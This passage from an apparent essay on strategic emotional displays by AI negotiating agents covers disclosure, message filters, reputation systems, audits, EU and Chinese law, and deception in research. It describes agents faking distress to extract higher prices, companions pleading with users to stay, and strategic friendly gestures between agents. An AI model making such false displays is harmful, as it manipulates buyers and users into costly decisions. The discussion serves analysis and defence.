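A general warning also discredits honest displays, as widespread faking does. Disclosing that an agent is a machine can also make it less effective. Sarkadi and colleagues cite a study in which bots that disclosed they were artificial were worse than people at promoting cooperation. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that maximum transparency is not always a good design goal, though users must still be able to judge how far to trust a system.

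Principals may fear that customers will resent the admission. *AI-washing* (2025), an experiment with about 400 people on firms' claims about using AI, offers only indirect evidence, because the firms were not using emotional displays. Average feelings of betrayal were 5.51 when a firm used AI and denied it, 5.06 when it used AI and said so, and 4.37 when it truthfully said that it used none. Admitting AI use rather than denying it reduced the sense of betrayal by about a third of a standard deviation, but did not remove it.

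The main objection to a warning is that people may respond to an emotional display even when they know it isn't genuine. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* uses "partial deception" for cases where people know they are dealing with a machine but still empathise with it or hesitate to hurt it. A warning does little to prevent this, whether or not it counts as deception. In the imagined pay negotiations of Ye and colleagues, employees still lowered their requests in response to anger they knew was fake.

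If the target uses an agent, a filter could keep emotional wording from directly influencing the agent's decisions. One program would extract the price, the conditions and any factual claims from the incoming message and pass only those to a second program, which would make the decision. For example, "I'm heartbroken, but I could let it go for $90 if you pay today" would become an offer of $90 that expires today.

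This would cost the buyer in the example between nothing and $6 when most displays were honest, and save up to $8 when most were bluffs. But false facts would still get through. A filter that removed only emotional expression would leave in a false claim about medical bills, while one that removed every doubtful claim would remove true ones as well. If the filter is a language model, the emotional message could also affect how it summarises the offer. None of the negotiation experiments described earlier tested such a filter.

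A marketplace can go further and make messages irrelevant to the price. Mirsky and colleagues point to mechanism design, the study of rules that make truthful reporting each party's best choice. For example, the marketplace could fix the camera's price at $80 and privately ask each side whether it accepts. Neither the shop with a $60 limit nor the buyer who values the camera at $100 could gain by pretending. But if the shop's limit were $85, the sale would fail, even though both sides would have accepted $90.

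### Reputation and audits

Being caught has greater consequences when identity is persistent. The marketplace would attach an agent's record to the shop, so the shop could not erase it by retiring Anna and launching Ben. Reputation systems can combine a buyer's own experience with reports from others. Sarkadi and colleagues describe simulations in which malicious deception destabilised cooperation between people and machines, and decentralised regulation helped restore it.

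New sellers would pay part of the cost, because buyers have no record by which to judge them, and a permanent record also raises privacy problems when the principal is a private person. The more serious objection is that reputation depends on detection, and a buyer may never learn what the shop would have accepted. A deposit that the shop forfeits for a proven false display could compensate for rare detection, but only if it is large. If a false complaint gains $10 when it goes undetected and the marketplace proves 5 percent of them false, faking pays until the penalty for each one exceeds:

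(0.95 × $10) ÷ 0.05 = $190

That is nearly twice what the camera is worth to the buyer, and a wrongly accused shop would lose the same amount.

An auditor with access to the agent's records could look for deception before anyone reported it. The records would have to show the version of the emotion policy in use, each display, and the limit behind it. The auditor could then look for cases where the agent complained about an offer it was ready to accept, and run controlled tests on a copy of the agent. If 2 percent of an agent's displays were false, the auditor would have to examine 149 randomly chosen displays for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one.

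The shop would want an independent auditor rather than a public log, because the records would reveal its limits. A log of a learned policy also records what the agent displayed but not why. Mirsky and colleagues argue that evaluators must also examine how displays affect users' decisions, which requires studies with people.

The choice between these options should depend on whether the target will ever find out if the expression was truthful. An agent that expresses regret in a repeated game is promising something that the other player can check in the next round, so tying the regret to a binding move keeps its value with only a modest drawback. Distress at a single offer usually implies a limit that the buyer will never see. Unless the marketplace audits that distress, an overseer would lose little by forbidding it, because the agent could simply say that it refuses the offer.

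### What the law reaches

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative and deceptive systems under Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025. A system falls under the main ban if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
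- They cause someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

The camera agent's complaint may well meet the first three conditions, but an overpayment of $10 is hardly significant harm. A companion that kept an isolated user talking for hours every night would be a stronger case, since under the Act's preamble harm can be psychological or financial and can build up over time. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely. Fines for breaking these bans can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

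The words "aim or effect" matter for learned displays because a developer cannot escape the ban just by showing that nobody intended the distortion. However, the word "purposefully" leaves room for argument about techniques that an agent picked up in training. The preamble says that common and legitimate commercial practices are not in themselves manipulative if they comply with other laws.

Since 2 August 2026, the transparency rules in Article 50 have required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This removes the advantage a program gains when people believe a human controls its displays, but providers do not have to disclose that the displays are strategic. The article also requires those who use systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, to inform the people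 exposed to them. That duty does not cover an agent that only shows emotion or that reads it from typed text.

European consumer law may cover some cases that the AI Act misses. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from misleading consumers in ways likely to change a purchasing decision, and does not require significant harm. A shop whose agent falsely claims that an offer is below cost would risk breaching the directive. It is much less clear whether an agent's statement that "your offer upsets me" is misleading in the same sense.

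China's rules on humanlike interaction services address emotional displays more directly. They took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba were to disable humanlike custom agents before the deadline. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft covered services that simulate human personality and communication and interact emotionally with the public. It prohibited emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions. It also required providers to remind users that they were talking to AI and to let users of companion services leave without obstruction. A companion that begged a departing user to stay would be hard to defend under that wording, but the draft would not obviously cover a selling agent that occasionally sounded upset.

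Neither the AI Act's rules on manipulation and transparency nor the Chinese draft deals specifically with two agents negotiating with each other. The European ban covers distorting a person's behaviour, and the duty to inform protects people who interact with a system directly. If a seller's agent pleads with a buyer's agent, which then overpays, the buyer loses money even though no one manipulated the buyer's own decision. The ban could become relevant if the buyer's agent passed on the plea and the buyer approved the deal because of it. The seller may still be responsible under general contract and fraud law.

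This gap will matter more as agents represent people who compete with each other. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents act for two employees, Alice and Carol, who both want the same project. A valid staffing plan requires one of them to concede. *Trilemma* examines the agents' friendly gestures and offers of favours, and notes that these can be strategic and do not necessarily reflect concern for the other employee. An employee who reads only the final plan would not know that such a gesture had influenced it.

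### Consent and debriefing

Researchers who study these displays often have to deceive their participants. De Melo and colleagues let participants believe that a person was behind a scripted face, and Jahan and Mell ran a webcam check to make participants believe that an avatar would show their expressions. Participants who knew the truth might have behaved differently.

The usual safeguards in studies that deceive participants are consent, review by an ethics board, and a debriefing in which the researchers explain what was false. Consent is incomplete because people agree to take part without knowing everything about the study. The American Psychological Association's ethics code therefore allows deception only when the study's value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. It forbids deceiving people about research likely to cause severe emotional distress, and requires researchers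 to let participants withdraw their data once they learn the truth.

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reversed the more common deception, in which participants are told that artificial agents are human. Its participants read that artificial agents held or controlled some of the positions in the game, when every player was human. The researchers told them the truth about their pay and the consequences of their choices, and debriefed everyone at the end of the session. Limiting the deception in this way partly answers the objection of experimental economists, many of whom reject deception altogether because participants who expect lies may stop believing the rules of the game.

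Debriefing can correct participants' false beliefs about who was playing, but it cannot undo the guilt they have already felt about a robot. It also affects later studies, because people who learn that their last "human" opponent was a script may doubt the next one. Experiments on trust in emotional displays will then increasingly measure the reactions of people whom other researchers have already deceived.
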